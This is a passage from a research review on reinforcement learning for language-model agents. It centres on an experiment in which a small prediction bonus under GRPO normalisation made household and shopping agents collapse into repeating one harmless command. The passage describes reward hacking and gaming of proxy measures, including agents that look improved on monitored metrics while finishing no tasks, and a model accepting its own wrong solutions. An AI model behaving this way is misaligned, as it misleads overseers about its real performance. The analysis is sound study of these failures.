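| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

On the Llama model, the changes cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 per cent. These runs used benchmarks of at most 500 problems, so they are a better test of whether the changes protect individual answers than of whether they prevent the collapse seen on DAPO.

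Ding tested variety more directly, with a bonus for keeping the answers balanced across the whole batch. The bonus stopped the small network from giving one answer to everything. But the network then sorted the problems by some feature unrelated to the task. Sorting this way can make answers varied and perfectly consistent without making them correct, and the network's accuracy still fell to chance.

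### Making the majority right more often

If self-agreement rewards mainly amplify what a model already knows, improving the model beforehand should help. Rahman and colleagues further trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, then on worked solutions that included the reasoning. Rewarding the model for matching its own majority answer now produced substantial gains. It did not when the solutions left out the reasoning, so the extra mathematical text was not enough by itself.

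Checking answers with an external tool can correct the vote during training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, and gives more weight to answers that pass such a check. This helps most on hard problems.

He and colleagues had a model judge its own solutions to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, and rewarded the solutions it accepted. Countdown solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Accuracy rose well above the level reached with an entropy reward. At around 200 updates, the model began producing wrong solutions that it accepted but that a program doing the arithmetic would have rejected. The share of correct rewards fell, then recovered to above half.

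## Agents paid to predict their next observation: the 2026 experiment

Unlike majority voting, a prediction reward compares the model's answer with something outside the model. The agent writes down what it expects to see next and acts, and the environment then shows whether it was right. In Wang's experiment, the household agents still learned to do nothing, even though this check was accurate at every step.

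### The appeal of a prediction reward

When only success is rewarded, an agent learns little more from a group with one success than from an all-fail group, as Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tev*. All the failures get the same negative advantage, whether the agent was one move short or never got started. They propose rewarding progress directly. To measure it, they built 1,170 computing and mathematics tasks backwards from hidden correct solutions, so that a program could check the agent's files against the right intermediate results after every turn.

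Few environments come with such a solution, but every environment returns a next observation, and a program can compare a prediction with it using very little compute. Designers also hope that practice in predicting will improve the agent's choices. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) set out this reasoning in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* Initial training teaches a language model how text continues, but does not directly teach it what will happen after an action. Several recent methods therefore train agents to predict the next observation.

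### The design

Wang trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on ALFWorld, using GRPO. In each training step the model attempted eight chores four times each, and a run lasted 150 steps, or 4,800 attempts. The reward was the usual 10 for success and −0.1 for an invalid action.

Along with each action, the agent filled in a short form about the next observation. The form asked where the agent would be, whether it would see any objects, and what state the receptacle (a drawer or a fridge, for example) would be in. Fixed rules compared the form with what the game returned and gave it a score from 0 to 1. No second model judged the predictions, so the agent had no judge to fool. The bonus for each step was

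0.1 × (score of this prediction − score of the previous prediction)

Suppose five predictions in a row score 0.3, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0 and 0.6. The bonuses are +0.04, 0, +0.03 and −0.04, which add up to 0.03. That is 0.1 times the difference between the last score and the first, so the total for an episode can never exceed 0.1.

For comparison, Wang trained the same models with the same settings but no bonus, three times at 4 billion parameters and once at each of the other sizes. During training, each model played 32 test games every five training steps. A test this small can easily be off by 9 points, so the final models also played a longer test of 140 games.

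Wang wrote down forecasts before the runs finished and published a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so anyone can check that the forecasts did not change after the results were known.

### From early gains to zero

| Model | Best early score with the bonus (per cent) | First test with no successes (training step) | Final score with the bonus (per cent) | Final score without it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
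| 1.7 billion | No lasting gain | 30 | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| 4 billion | 34.4, at training step 25 | 85 | 0.7 | 44.1 (mean of three runs) |
| 8 billion | 40.6, at training step 20 | 65 | 0.0 | 45.0 |

The final scores come from the 140-game test, where 0.7 per cent is a single game.

The two larger models trained with the bonus peaked below the scores that their comparison runs eventually reached, although both were ahead early in training. An experimenter who stopped at training step 25 could have reported that the bonus sped up learning. At 8 billion parameters, the shortfall was hard to see during training because the comparison run averaged only 32.8 per cent in its last six small tests, compared with 45.0 per cent in the longer test.

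The decline began at about training step 45 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 48 in the 8-billion-parameter model. In the smallest model it began between steps 15 and 20, after one score of 18.8 per cent that could easily have been noise. All three models ended up predicting perfectly and finishing no chores, and the smallest spent its last 120 training steps in that state.

A second run at 4 billion parameters, with a different random seed, also ended with no successes in 140 games. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that result extends to 2.7 per cent, so the model could still have a small chance of success. All the collapsed models also scored zero on ALFWorld's separate set of unseen games, where the comparison runs scored 18.6 per cent at the smallest size, an average of 41.9 per cent at the middle size and 39.3 per cent at the largest.

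### What the collapsed agent does

Wang replayed twelve episodes with the collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model and twelve with a healthy model of the same size.

| Measure | Healthy model | Collapsed model |
|---|---|---|
| Places visited per episode | 4.6 | 1.25 |
| Actions that repeat the previous action | 21% | 93% |
| Entropy of the situations visited | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Invalid actions | 17.3% | 0.5% |

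In a fifty-step episode, the collapsed agent changed its action only three or four times and usually stayed in one place. An agent that stands at one cupboard and repeats a harmless command can fill in the whole form correctly every time, because its location, the objects in view and the state of the cupboard stay the same.

By most measures a developer might monitor, this agent had improved. It gave an invalid command about once in 200 steps, compared with about once in six for the healthy agent. All its predictions were correct and in the required format. An agent that explores a kitchen gives more invalid commands and makes more wrong predictions, because it tries commands that may not work and opens cupboards whose contents it does not know. Only the success rate, episode length and repetition showed that something had gone wrong.

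Policy entropy would have signalled the collapse only briefly, because it fell as the models collapsed and then rose again, to 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52 from the smallest of the three models to the largest. These levels follow the order of the original models' entropies, which is consistent with the KL penalty pulling each model back towards its starting point. The wording of a reply can become more varied while the action in it stays the same, and the rise in entropy brought no successes.

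The collapsed behaviour also earned less total reward than the behaviour it replaced. The small comparison model finished 17.9 per cent of its chores, worth about 1.8 per episode. Even if it played all fifty steps and made invalid moves at the healthy model's rate, the penalties would cost it less than 0.9. The collapsed agent could earn at most 0.1. Both the proxy return and the true return fell, so this is not reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues formally define it. GRPO is meant to raise the return, but it lowered it here because of how it compares the attempts in a group.

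### A forecast that failed

Wang had forecast that weaker models would collapse earlier and that the 8-billion-parameter model would collapse last. The smallest model did collapse first, at about the training step Wang had predicted, but the largest reached zero 20 steps before the middle one.

Wang now describes the timing as a race between learning to predict and learning the task. A larger model learns both faster. It finishes more chores early on, which explains the higher early peak, but it also learns sooner how to make its surroundings predictable. Model size therefore does not determine which process wins.

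This explanation came after the results, and it could fit almost any order of collapse unless someone measures the two speeds separately. The order is also uncertain. The second run at 4 billion parameters first scored zero at training step 55, ahead of the 8-billion-parameter model at step 65. Changing the group size moved the collapse to step 135 with groups of eight and step 80 with groups of sixteen, although Wang had expected the larger groups to delay it more. Runs of the same model differ so much that a single run at 8 billion parameters cannot show whether that size collapses earlier or later than the 4-billion-parameter model. The early collapse of the smallest model is better supported, since it came 25 steps before any of these others, but it too rests on a single run.

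### A shop and a set of hidden rules

Wang repeated the experiment on WebShop with the 4-billion-parameter model. Full success earns 1 on WebShop, compared with 10 on ALFWorld, so a bonus of up to 0.1 is ten times larger relative to the success reward. WebShop also gives partial credit, so failed attempts differ in reward.

With a catalogue of 1,000 products, the agent's success rate stayed below 10 per cent throughout training. In a final test of 200 shopping tasks, it was 0.5 per cent, compared with 60.0 per cent without the bonus. Every action the agent took was valid, so badly formatted commands did not cause the failure.

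With the full catalogue of 1.18 million products, the agent kept pace with the comparison run for about 60 training steps. Its performance then declined, and from about step 105 it bought nothing fully suitable. The final scores were 0.5 per cent with the bonus and 28.5 per cent without it. The two versions failed at different times and in different ways. Wang attributes this to how soon differences in the bonus outweigh differences in the task reward within a group.

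Wang built the third environment, HiddenRule-Gym, as a synthetic world of rooms and devices. The agent has to work out a hidden rule, for example that it must operate devices in a certain order. The 1.7-billion-parameter model could barely do this even without a bonus. It succeeded in 10.7 per cent of 140 test games, while choosing valid actions at random succeeds in 7.7 per cent.

With the bonus, the model's predictions were 99 per cent correct within about 20 training steps. Its success rate was 14.3 per cent, too close to 10.7 per cent to count as a difference. No absorbing state formed, but this does not show that the environment is safe, because the model had almost no success to lose. The bonus did some damage that was not visible in the success rate. An unrewarded measure of how well the model kept track of its surroundings fell from 0.51 to 0.24. When Wang shifted the reward towards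 features that mattered for the task, this measure held at 0.49, though success did not improve.

HiddenRule-Gym also provides the best evidence that a prediction reward can help. Because the world is synthetic, Wang could calculate exactly how much a set of predicted features reveals about the state of the world:

coverage = (information the features give about the state) / (entropy of the state)

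A coverage of 1 would mean that the features determine the state completely. In a series of runs with mean-only normalisation, rewarding predictions of features with a coverage of 0.48 gave a success rate of 34.3 per cent. At a coverage of 0.90, success fell back to 10.7 per cent and only 70 to 80 per cent of predictions were right, so the predictions had probably become too hard for a model of this size. Part of the gain over the run without a bonus may come from the normalisation, because that run used ordinary group normalisation. Each level of coverage had only one run, and the scores between these two levels rose and fell without a clear pattern.

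### How far the result reaches

Eleven ALFWorld and WebShop runs kept this bonus throughout and left the division by the standard deviation in place, and all of them collapsed. A drop from 45 per cent to zero is far too large to be noise in the test, so even a single run is good evidence that collapse happens, though poor evidence about its timing or about smaller differences between versions of the bonus. Wang's original abstract, from July 2026, said that the prediction reward drove every ALFWorld run into the absorbing state. The revised paper limits the claim to runs that keep the bonus and the normalisation unchanged, because some modified versions did not collapse.

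The experiments all come from one researcher and use one family of models, one agent program and one kind of prediction form. Wang also trained with a quarter of the usual budget, 32 attempts per training step instead of 128, which may be the most important limitation. A Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on the full budget without a bonus, reached 67.2 per cent on ALFWorld, well above the 4-billion-parameter comparison runs. If collapse depends on whether a model finds predictable behaviour before it learns the tasks, a model that learns them that well might avoid it. Wang did not test the bonus on the full budget.

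No other group appears to have published a replication by early December 2026. Hu and colleagues use a bonus of the same form, 0.25 times the change in a score. Their 27-billion-parameter model improved from fully solving 12 per cent of attempts to 16 per cent on the computing and mathematics part of the Agents' Last Exam benchmark. But their score measures how much of the work is correct, so an agent that repeats one harmless command earns no bonus. They also checked fourteen ways of gaming the score, and all of them scored zero.

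Che and colleagues ran the most similar test of a prediction reward, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO. Their model did not collapse. Its success rate on ALFWorld rose from 11.5 to 37.3 per cent, and the share of steps it spent in loops fell from 24.7 to 3.3 per cent. During training, though, the model read situations and actions that another model had recorded in advance, and predicted what came next. Because it never chose an action, it could not earn reward by making its surroundings more predictable, as Wang's agents did. The two studies also differ in the model, in how they scored predictions and in whether finishing a chore earned a reward during training, so comparing them cannot prove that control over the actions explains the different results.

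Che and colleagues also tested whether the benefit came from predicting correctly. They trained one model to predict observations taken from unrelated moments and rewarded another by coin toss.

| Training | Correct predictions (per cent) | Success in one attempt (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 11.5 |
| True next observation | 57.0 | 37.3 |
| Unrelated observation | 27.3 | 34.6 |
| Coin toss | 52.8 | 30.4 |

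The model trained on unrelated observations kept about nine tenths of the gain in success, although it had become much worse at predicting. Even the model trained on coin tosses kept about three quarters. Much of the improvement may have come from learning to write usable commands. Before training, 63 per cent of steps contained no action that the game could carry out, and after any of the three kinds of training, fewer than 20 per cent did. When the prompt no longer listed the permitted actions, the model trained on true observations succeeded in only 9.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 14.5 per cent for the model trained on unrelated observations and 14.3 per cent for the model trained on coin tosses.

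## How a small bonus comes to dominate training

In Wang's experiment, a bonus worth at most 0.1 per episode influenced training almost as much as a reward of 10 for finishing a chore, because GRPO rescales the rewards in each group before using them.

### A limit on the wrong quantity

The bonuses for an episode add up to at most 0.1, because every prediction score between the first and the last cancels out. This limits how much they can add to the return, but GRPO trains on advantages, which compare the attempts in a group and measure the differences in units of the group's standard deviation.

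For example, an agent might fail at the same chore four times without taking any invalid actions, with its prediction score rising by 0.2 during the first attempt, 0.5 during the second, 0.1 during the third and 0.8 during the fourth.

| Rise in prediction score | Bonus with coefficient 0.1 | Bonus with coefficient 0.01 | Advantage with either coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.002 | −0.63 |
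| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 | +0.32 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | −0.95 |
| 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.008 | +1.26 |

The standard deviation here divides the sum of squared differences by three. Dividing by four instead gives advantages of −0.73, +0.37, −1.10 and +1.46. Either way, the smaller coefficient leaves the advantages unchanged, because it shrinks the differences and the standard deviation by the same factor.

If the fourth attempt finishes the chore, the returns become 0.02, 0.05, 0.01 and 10.08, and the advantages become −0.501, −0.495, −0.503 and +1.500. Without the bonus, the advantages would be −0.5 for each failure and +1.5 for the success. Among the three failures, the gap in advantage between the best and worst predictor has shrunk from 1.26 to 0.008.

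A single success therefore makes the bonus negligible within its group. The problem is that the division gives groups with no successes too much weight relative to groups with one. Without the division, the largest advantage would be 0.04 in the all-fail group and about 7.5 in the group with a success, a ratio of nearly 190 to 1. With the division, they are 1.26 and 1.5. A group whose attempts differ only in how well the agent predicted its surroundings then affects the model about as much as a group that includes an example of how to do the chore.

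Research on other problems has found the same effect. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, for a model with only two possible outputs and very large groups, the advantage depends only on which output has the higher reward, not on how much higher it is. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) studied language models that earn a main reward for a correct answer and an extra one for a short answer, with each reward normalised separately. If all eight answers in a group are correct and one scores 0.01 lower for length, that answer gets a score of −2.47. In a group with four correct and four wrong answers, each wrong answer gets −1.87. Training can therefore penalise a correct but slightly long answer more than a wrong one.

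### When the coefficient cancels

The general case follows from writing out the return of one attempt in an all-fail group:

return = *C* + λ*s* − *p*

Here *C* is the task reward that all the attempts share, λ is the coefficient, *s* is the rise in the prediction score and *p* is the total penalty for invalid actions. Subtracting the group mean removes *C*. The advantage is

[λ(*s* − mean *s*) − (*p* − mean *p*)] / (standard deviation of λ*s* − *p*, plus ε)

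where ε is the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, one millionth in this case. If every attempt has the same penalty, the terms in *p* disappear and the standard deviation is λ times σ, the standard deviation of *s*. Dividing the top and bottom by λ leaves

(*s* − mean *s*) / (σ + ε/λ)

The coefficient λ now appears only in the term with ε. In the example above, σ is 0.316, so λ would have to fall to about three millionths before the advantages halved.

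Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the same expression in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* for a model that learns from majority votes. They give every answer that agrees with the majority a reward of 1 and every other answer −1, then adjust the rewards of the agreeing answers by up to 0.05 according to traits such as confidence. When the answers in a group differ, the vote still accounts for most of the difference in reward. When they are unanimous, the model would learn nothing from the vote alone, but the adjustment produces advantages of ordinary size.

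The amplification did no visible harm in that experiment. After two passes through 30 competition problems, one version of the adjustment raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points over plain voting. Two passes are too few to show a slow collapse, but the result illustrates that the algebra describes only how strongly a signal acts, and that whether the signal helps depends on what it rewards.

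The cancellation also requires the variation in λ*s* to be much larger than both the variation in penalties and ε. If the penalties vary much more than the bonus, the advantage approaches −(*p* − mean *p*) divided by the standard deviation of *p*, which doesn't contain λ because the bonus no longer matters. The coefficient makes a difference when the two kinds of variation are of similar size. A single invalid action incurs a penalty of 0.1, equal to the maximum bonus for an entire episode, so penalties probably outweigh the bonus in many groups early in training, when the agent still gives many invalid commands.

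### Two hundred steps in one comparison

The examples so far have compared whole attempts. Wang's program instead treats each step as a separate sample with its own reward. It normalises rewards over all the steps in a group, so four attempts of fifty steps each make a pool of 200 samples.

Pooling raises the largest possible advantage. Among *n* values, no value can be more than (*n* − 1)/√*n* standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.5 for four values and about 14 for 200. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), a paper on catching cheats during training, states the same limit and shows that a sample approaches it when its reward is far below all the others in its group. In Wang's all-fail groups, advantages reached sizes of 5 to 9, both positive and negative, which would be impossible if only four returns were compared.

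Pooling also undoes the protection that telescoping was supposed to give. Suppose an agent that has been repeating a harmless command and predicting perfectly opens an unfamiliar cupboard. It gets only 0.4 of its form right and receives a bonus of −0.06. On the next step it repeats the command, predicts perfectly again and receives +0.06. The two bonuses cancel over the episode, but training treats the steps separately, so it penalises opening the cupboard and rewards repeating the command. If nothing else differs among the 200 steps, the two advantages are about −10 and +10. Two such detours in the pool give advantages of about ±7, and four give about ±5. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured, but they fall in the range that Wang recorded. They would be the same with a coefficient of 0.01.

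This explains how a bonus for improvement can keep an agent in a state where it has nothing left to improve. Staying there earns zero, but training discourages the first step of every attempt to leave.

If one of the 200 steps also carries the reward of 10 for success, the standard deviation rises to about 0.71, and the gap between the advantages for opening the cupboard and for repeating the command falls from 20 to 0.17.

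### From failures to familiar places

The more often the agent fails, the more often the bonus alone drives training, which creates a feedback loop. When every attempt in a group fails, training favours steps with predictable results. The agent then tries fewer unfamiliar commands and visits fewer places, so it finishes fewer chores. More groups contain no success, so more of the training signal comes from the prediction bonus.

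The loop speeds up as it runs. If every chore were equally hard, an agent that finished 34 per cent of its chores would fail all four attempts in 19 per cent of groups. An agent that finished 17 per cent would fail all four in 47 per cent of groups, and one that finished 5 per cent would do so in 81 per cent.

Wang logged the share of all-fail groups in the runs with groups of eight and sixteen. With groups of eight, the share rose from 0.5–0.6 to 1.00 and stayed there, while the test games produced no successes. With groups of sixteen, it reached 1.00 at about step 75 and also stayed there. A reconstruction of the original run with groups of four shows it rising from about 0.65 to above 0.9. In healthy runs, it fell to about 0.25 as the agents learned their chores.

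Once the agent predicts perfectly and always fails, its prediction score stops changing, so it gets no bonus, and no attempt earns the reward for success. The only remaining differences in reward come from occasional invalid actions, which contain no information about how to do a chore.

Runs without the bonus also start with many all-fail groups. In those groups, the division amplifies the penalty for invalid actions, which teaches the agent to write commands that the game accepts. This helps the agent progress towards finishing a chore, and none of those runs collapsed. Amplification therefore causes collapse only when the amplified signal leads away from the task.

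### Removing one part at a time

If the coefficient cancels, making the bonus smaller should not help. Wang predicted this and trained the 4-billion-parameter model with coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The largest advantages in all-fail groups were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend over the tenfold range. All three runs collapsed, averaging success rates of 1.0, 0.0 and 1.0 per cent in the last six tests during training. The run with the smallest coefficient collapsed even though its bonus could change an episode's return by at most a thousandth of the reward for one chore.

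This result alone does not show that the bonus produced the large advantages. The advantage is also independent of the coefficient when penalties dominate, and with a coefficient of 0.01, the bonus at any step is at most a tenth of the penalty for an invalid action. Wang acknowledges this ambiguity and did not log how much of the variation came from each source. Two facts suggest that the bonus was responsible. The comparison runs had the same penalty but did not collapse. Also, the recorded advantages were large in both directions, whereas a rare penalty produces large negative advantages but only small positive ones.

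The removal tests give stronger evidence. All the runs below used the 4-billion-parameter model and the same random seed. The two columns of results come from the last six small tests during training and the longer test of 140 games.

| Bonus | Division by the standard deviation | All-fail groups | Success in the last six tests (per cent) | Success in 140 games (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Kept | 1.0 | 0.7 |
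| No | Yes | Kept | 49.5 | 42.9 |
| Yes | No | Kept | 51.6 | 52.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Dropped | 39.6 | 40.7 |
| No | No | Kept | 52.6 | 57.9 |

Removing any one of the three ingredients prevented the collapse. The model trained with mean-only normalisation had the same bonus at the same coefficient, but its predictions were right only 49 to 64 per cent of the time, so it never became perfectly predictable. Dropping the all-fail groups while keeping the division also worked, though it discarded 23 to 77 per cent of the samples at each step. This run finished below the one with mean-only normalisation, which may be due to the lost data or to chance, since healthy runs of this model that differ only in their random seed can finish up to 17 points apart.

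With mean-only normalisation, the bonus did no harm but brought no benefit either. In the longer test, the model scored 52.9 per cent with the bonus and 57.9 per cent without it, a difference well within the noise.

WebShop fits this account less well. Removing the division also raised the agent's success rate there, from 1.0 to 59.4 per cent with the small catalogue, against 60.4 per cent without a bonus. But WebShop gives partial credit, and according to Wang there were no groups in which every attempt failed outright. The proposed explanation is that differences in prediction can still outweigh differences in the task score. The size of the rewards makes that doubtful, because missing one of four requested conditions lowers the score by 0.25, more than twice what the bonus can add in an episode. If all the purchases in a group scored the same, only the bonus would separate them, but nobody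 has counted how many such groups there were. The improvement shows that the division matters on WebShop, but not that the mechanism is the same.

Another test suggests that the size of the advantage alone does not explain the damage. Wang normalised the bonus separately from the task reward and capped its contribution at 0.1, a method similar to that of *GDPO* (2026), which normalises each of several rewards separately. The agent did not collapse, but two runs ended at 27.9 and 32.1 per cent in the longer test, below comparison runs at 42.9 and 40.7. The bonus contributed at most 0.066 to 0.077 to an advantage in these runs, less than the 0.098 it contributed in the healthy run with mean-only normalisation. Separate normalisation scales the bonus to the same size however little the predictions differ, while mean-only normalisation lets it shrink as they become more alike.

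### Other ways of computing the advantage

Wang also gave the bonus to models trained with four other algorithms, so we can check whether the division within a group is the decisive step.

| Algorithm | How it scales the advantage | Success with the bonus (per cent) | Success without it (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Divides by the group's standard deviation | 1.0 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | The same, with an added comparison of actions from the same situation | 0.0 | Not tested |
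| PPO | No comparison within a group; a second network supplies the expectation | 37.5 | Not tested |
| RLOO | Subtracts the mean of the other attempts and does not divide | 40.6 | 44.8 |
| REINFORCE++ | Divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch | 48.4 | 55.2 |

GiGPO, a method by Feng and colleagues, does better than plain GRPO when the reward measures only the task. With the bonus, its success rate stayed between 19 and 34 per cent for about 45 training steps and then fell to zero. GiGPO groups actions more finely, which creates more groups in which only the bonus differs.

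RLOO is very close to mean-only normalisation. It subtracts the mean of the other attempts from each reward. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the resulting advantages are *G*/(*G* − 1) times those from subtracting the group mean, for a group of *G*, or 4/3 times for a group of four. RLOO's survival therefore mostly confirms the earlier removal test.

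REINFORCE++ is the more informative case because it does divide by a standard deviation, but it calculates this over the whole batch, so one success anywhere in the batch makes it large. If chores are equally hard and 5 per cent of attempts succeed, 81 per cent of groups of four contain no success, compared with only 19 per cent of batches of 32. By the end of the run with the bonus, 37.5 per cent of groups had no successes, 56 per cent of predictions were right and episodes averaged 34 steps. None of these algorithms had more than one run with the bonus, so the table supports distinguishing the runs that collapsed from those that didn't, but not ranking the latter.

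A bounded bonus can still be unsafe under PPO. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents in small grid worlds where they had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each agent had three "needs" that grew over time, and earned a reward whenever it reduced them. This reward telescopes too, and cannot total more than 0.75 in an episode. In half the runs, the agent also had a button that reset its needs at once. PPO learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button, compared with 71 of 80 without it.

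The failure did not depend on normalisation. In the half of those runs that left advantages unnormalised, the agents learned the task in none of the 40 runs with the button and in all 40 without it. This failure also differed from the one in the dark room, because the agents' choices stayed close to random instead of settling into a loop. An easy way to collect a bounded reward can evidently prevent learning by more than one route, and the division used in normalisation explains only the route that Wang found.

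Language models that solve mathematics problems show a related failure. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) reports a GRPO run that used a fixed process reward model's score as the reward for each step of a solution. The trained model stopped putting its answers in the required box, and accuracy fell to 4.3 per cent. With an added reward for correct answers, accuracy was 4.0 per cent. When the same process reward model was used only to estimate the expected reward partway through a solution, for calculating advantages, accuracy matched that of training on correct answers alone. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the division, but it is another case in which a task reward failed to counteract a dense one.

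*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) defends the division, arguing that it works as an automatic step size that adjusts each update to how much the rewards for that question vary. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division makes little difference when rewards are sparse and free of noise, but improves both quality and variety when they are dense and noisy. This fits Wang's results. The division is useful as long as differences in reward within a group reflect differences in the quality of the work.

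Removing the division can also hurt. *GDPO* compared GRPO with and without it on models that call software tools. Average accuracy was similar, at 30.2 per cent with the division and 29.3 per cent without it, but the share of correctly formatted replies was 76.3 per cent with it and zero without it. Without the division, the model learned nothing from the secondary reward, which the designers wanted it to learn.

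### Is this reward hacking?

The collapse does not fit the formal definition of reward hacking by Skalse and colleagues, because the measured reward fell along with the true reward. The fall was larger at 4 billion parameters than in the smallest model, since finishing 44 per cent of chores yields about 4.4 per episode before penalties, while the bonus yields at most 0.1. These figures are calculated from the published success rates and the reward formula, not recorded returns.

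The collapsed agents' prediction score rose to its maximum while their success fell to zero. This looks like reward hacking if the score counts as the proxy, but no part of the return rewarded a high score, and the agents had not maximised the bonus. The bonus rewarded changes in the score, so an agent that predicts perfectly from the first step to the last receives a total bonus of zero. To receive the full 0.1, an agent would have to get everything wrong in its first prediction and everything right in its last.

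Another reading is that GRPO was no longer maximising the return. Bay and Yearick show that subtracting the group mean leaves the objective unchanged but dividing by the standard deviation changes it. The change is mild when answers are marked only right or wrong. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that GRPO then maximises an increasing function of the probability of success, so a higher probability is still always better. By Bay and Yearick's formula, which assumes large groups, an extra percentage point counts about five times as much at a success rate of 1 per cent as at 50 per cent.

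The distortion can be worse with other rewards. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain outcomes. Dividing by the standard deviation made the models overconfident, while training without that step gave well-calibrated predictions. In Wang's runs, the weight on prediction depended on how often the agent failed, and was negligible in groups with a success but close to the weight on success in groups without one. In a fixed sum of the two rewards, the relative weights would not change with the failure rate. In the removal test, mean-only normalisation kept both rewards and prevented the collapse, which directly supports this reading.

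The lack of a task signal explains why further training did nothing for the collapsed agents, but not how they collapsed. When every attempt fails, the rewards contain no information about the task, and whatever else varies will move the policy. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that under GRPO the minimum noise in an update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. But in the reconstruction of the original run, about a third of the groups still contained a success when the share of all-fail groups began to rise. The comparison runs also began with many all-fail groups, but had fewer as the agents learned.

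The altered objective therefore best explains the decline, and the missing task signal explains what followed. These agents were reward hacking in the looser sense, because they did well on some measure while doing no useful work. But the coefficient made no difference and the check was already accurate at every step, so the term wrongly suggests that a smaller bonus or a more accurate check would have helped.

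Shang and colleagues' classification of faulty rewards includes such cases. They show that an error too small to cause reward hacking can still slow the rise of the true reward, and that its effect depends on the starting policy and the learning algorithm as well as on the reward. Metoyer's agents are a clear example. In the settings with the button, an episode that did not solve the task could earn at most 0.75, while each of 200 sampled layouts had a solution that earned at least 1.46. The best policy would press the button once or twice and then reach the goal. Metoyer therefore describes the result as a failure of the learner rather than of the reward's optimum.

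### Which signals are dangerous

Wang concludes from these experiments that, under group normalisation, an extra reward is dangerous if the agent can control it and it keeps varying within groups while it outweighs differences in the task reward. The size of the extra reward does not matter. Wang tested four other signals on the 4-billion-parameter model. The comparison runs averaged 44.1 per cent in the test of 140 games and 46.7 per cent in the last six tests during training.

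| Extra reward | Kept varying | Under the agent's control | Final success (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in prediction score | Yes, until the collapse | Yes | 0.7 |
| Random noise with the same variance | Yes | No | 23.4 (training tests only) |
| Rises in prediction accuracy | Yes | Yes | 32.1 |
| Correct answers to recall questions | Yes | Yes | 44.3 |
| Self-reported confidence | No | Yes | 38.6 |

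The random noise tested whether variation alone causes the collapse. Wang forecast that it would. The noise did a lot of damage, and the run never had the early gains seen with the prediction bonus, but the agent did not end up in an absorbing state. Amplified noise pushes the policy in a different direction at every step, so the policy cannot settle on one behaviour. After this result, Wang added control by the agent to the criterion.

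The reward for rising accuracy gave the agent a bonus when accuracy improved and no penalty when it declined. Wang expected it to be safe because an agent that had mastered prediction would have no more improvements to make. But accuracy levelled off at about 0.92 and kept fluctuating, so the agent received another reward each time it recovered from a mistake. At the end of training it was still collecting about 0.0095 per step, or nearly 0.5 over fifty steps. This reward does not telescope, since the falls no longer cancel the rises, and it has the same flaw as the one that sent Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle round in circles. The agent did worse than the comparison runs but did not collapse. The signal had counted as safe under the original criterion, which considered only variation after mastery. Because of this result and the one for recall questions, Wang widened the criterion to cover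 the whole period of learning.

The recall questions produced the opposite error. Wang predicted they would be harmless because the agent would quickly learn to answer them all. Instead, its accuracy climbed slowly from 0.65 to 0.95, so the reward kept varying and the revised criterion would have flagged it as dangerous. Yet the agent's final score was level with those of the comparison runs.

The reward for self-reported confidence at first behaved as predicted. The agent reported high confidence from the start, so the reward was nearly constant and there was little variation for the division to amplify. Success in the training tests was 49.5 per cent, the same as in the comparison run with the same seed. In the longer test, success was only 38.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 30.9 to 46.9), so it is unclear whether this reward did some harm.

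The criterion fits the collapses that Wang observed with extra rewards, but three of these tests (noise, rising accuracy and recall) helped to shape it, so they cannot also confirm it. The claim that a signal must have both properties to produce an absorbing state is better supported, since the two signals that lacked one of them did not produce such a state. Having both is not enough, because the rewards for rising accuracy and for recall had both and the agents trained on them did not collapse. Wang suggests that collapse may also require a trivial behaviour that completely satisfies the signal, as repeating one harmless command does for predictions, but has not tested this.

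## Collapse when only the task is rewarded

Yu Wang's household agents never collapsed when they trained without the prediction bonus. Other agents have collapsed with no reward for being predictable, so a prediction bonus is not the only cause of collapse. However, few of these experiments rewarded only the task. Most also subtracted a small penalty for each action or for a badly formatted reply, and these penalties can affect the results.

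### Repeated reasoning and the Echo Trap

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained Qwen2.5 models with half a billion parameters on three small games, and a larger model on WebShop. The models had to write out their reasoning before acting. The games were:

- Bandit, a single choice between two options with suggestive names. "Phoenix" always pays 0.15, while "Dragon" pays 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing, so it averages 0.25.
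- Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box onto a target. Solving it earns 10, and every action costs 0.1.
- Frozen Lake, a walk across slippery ice where only a third of moves go as intended. Reaching the goal earns 1.

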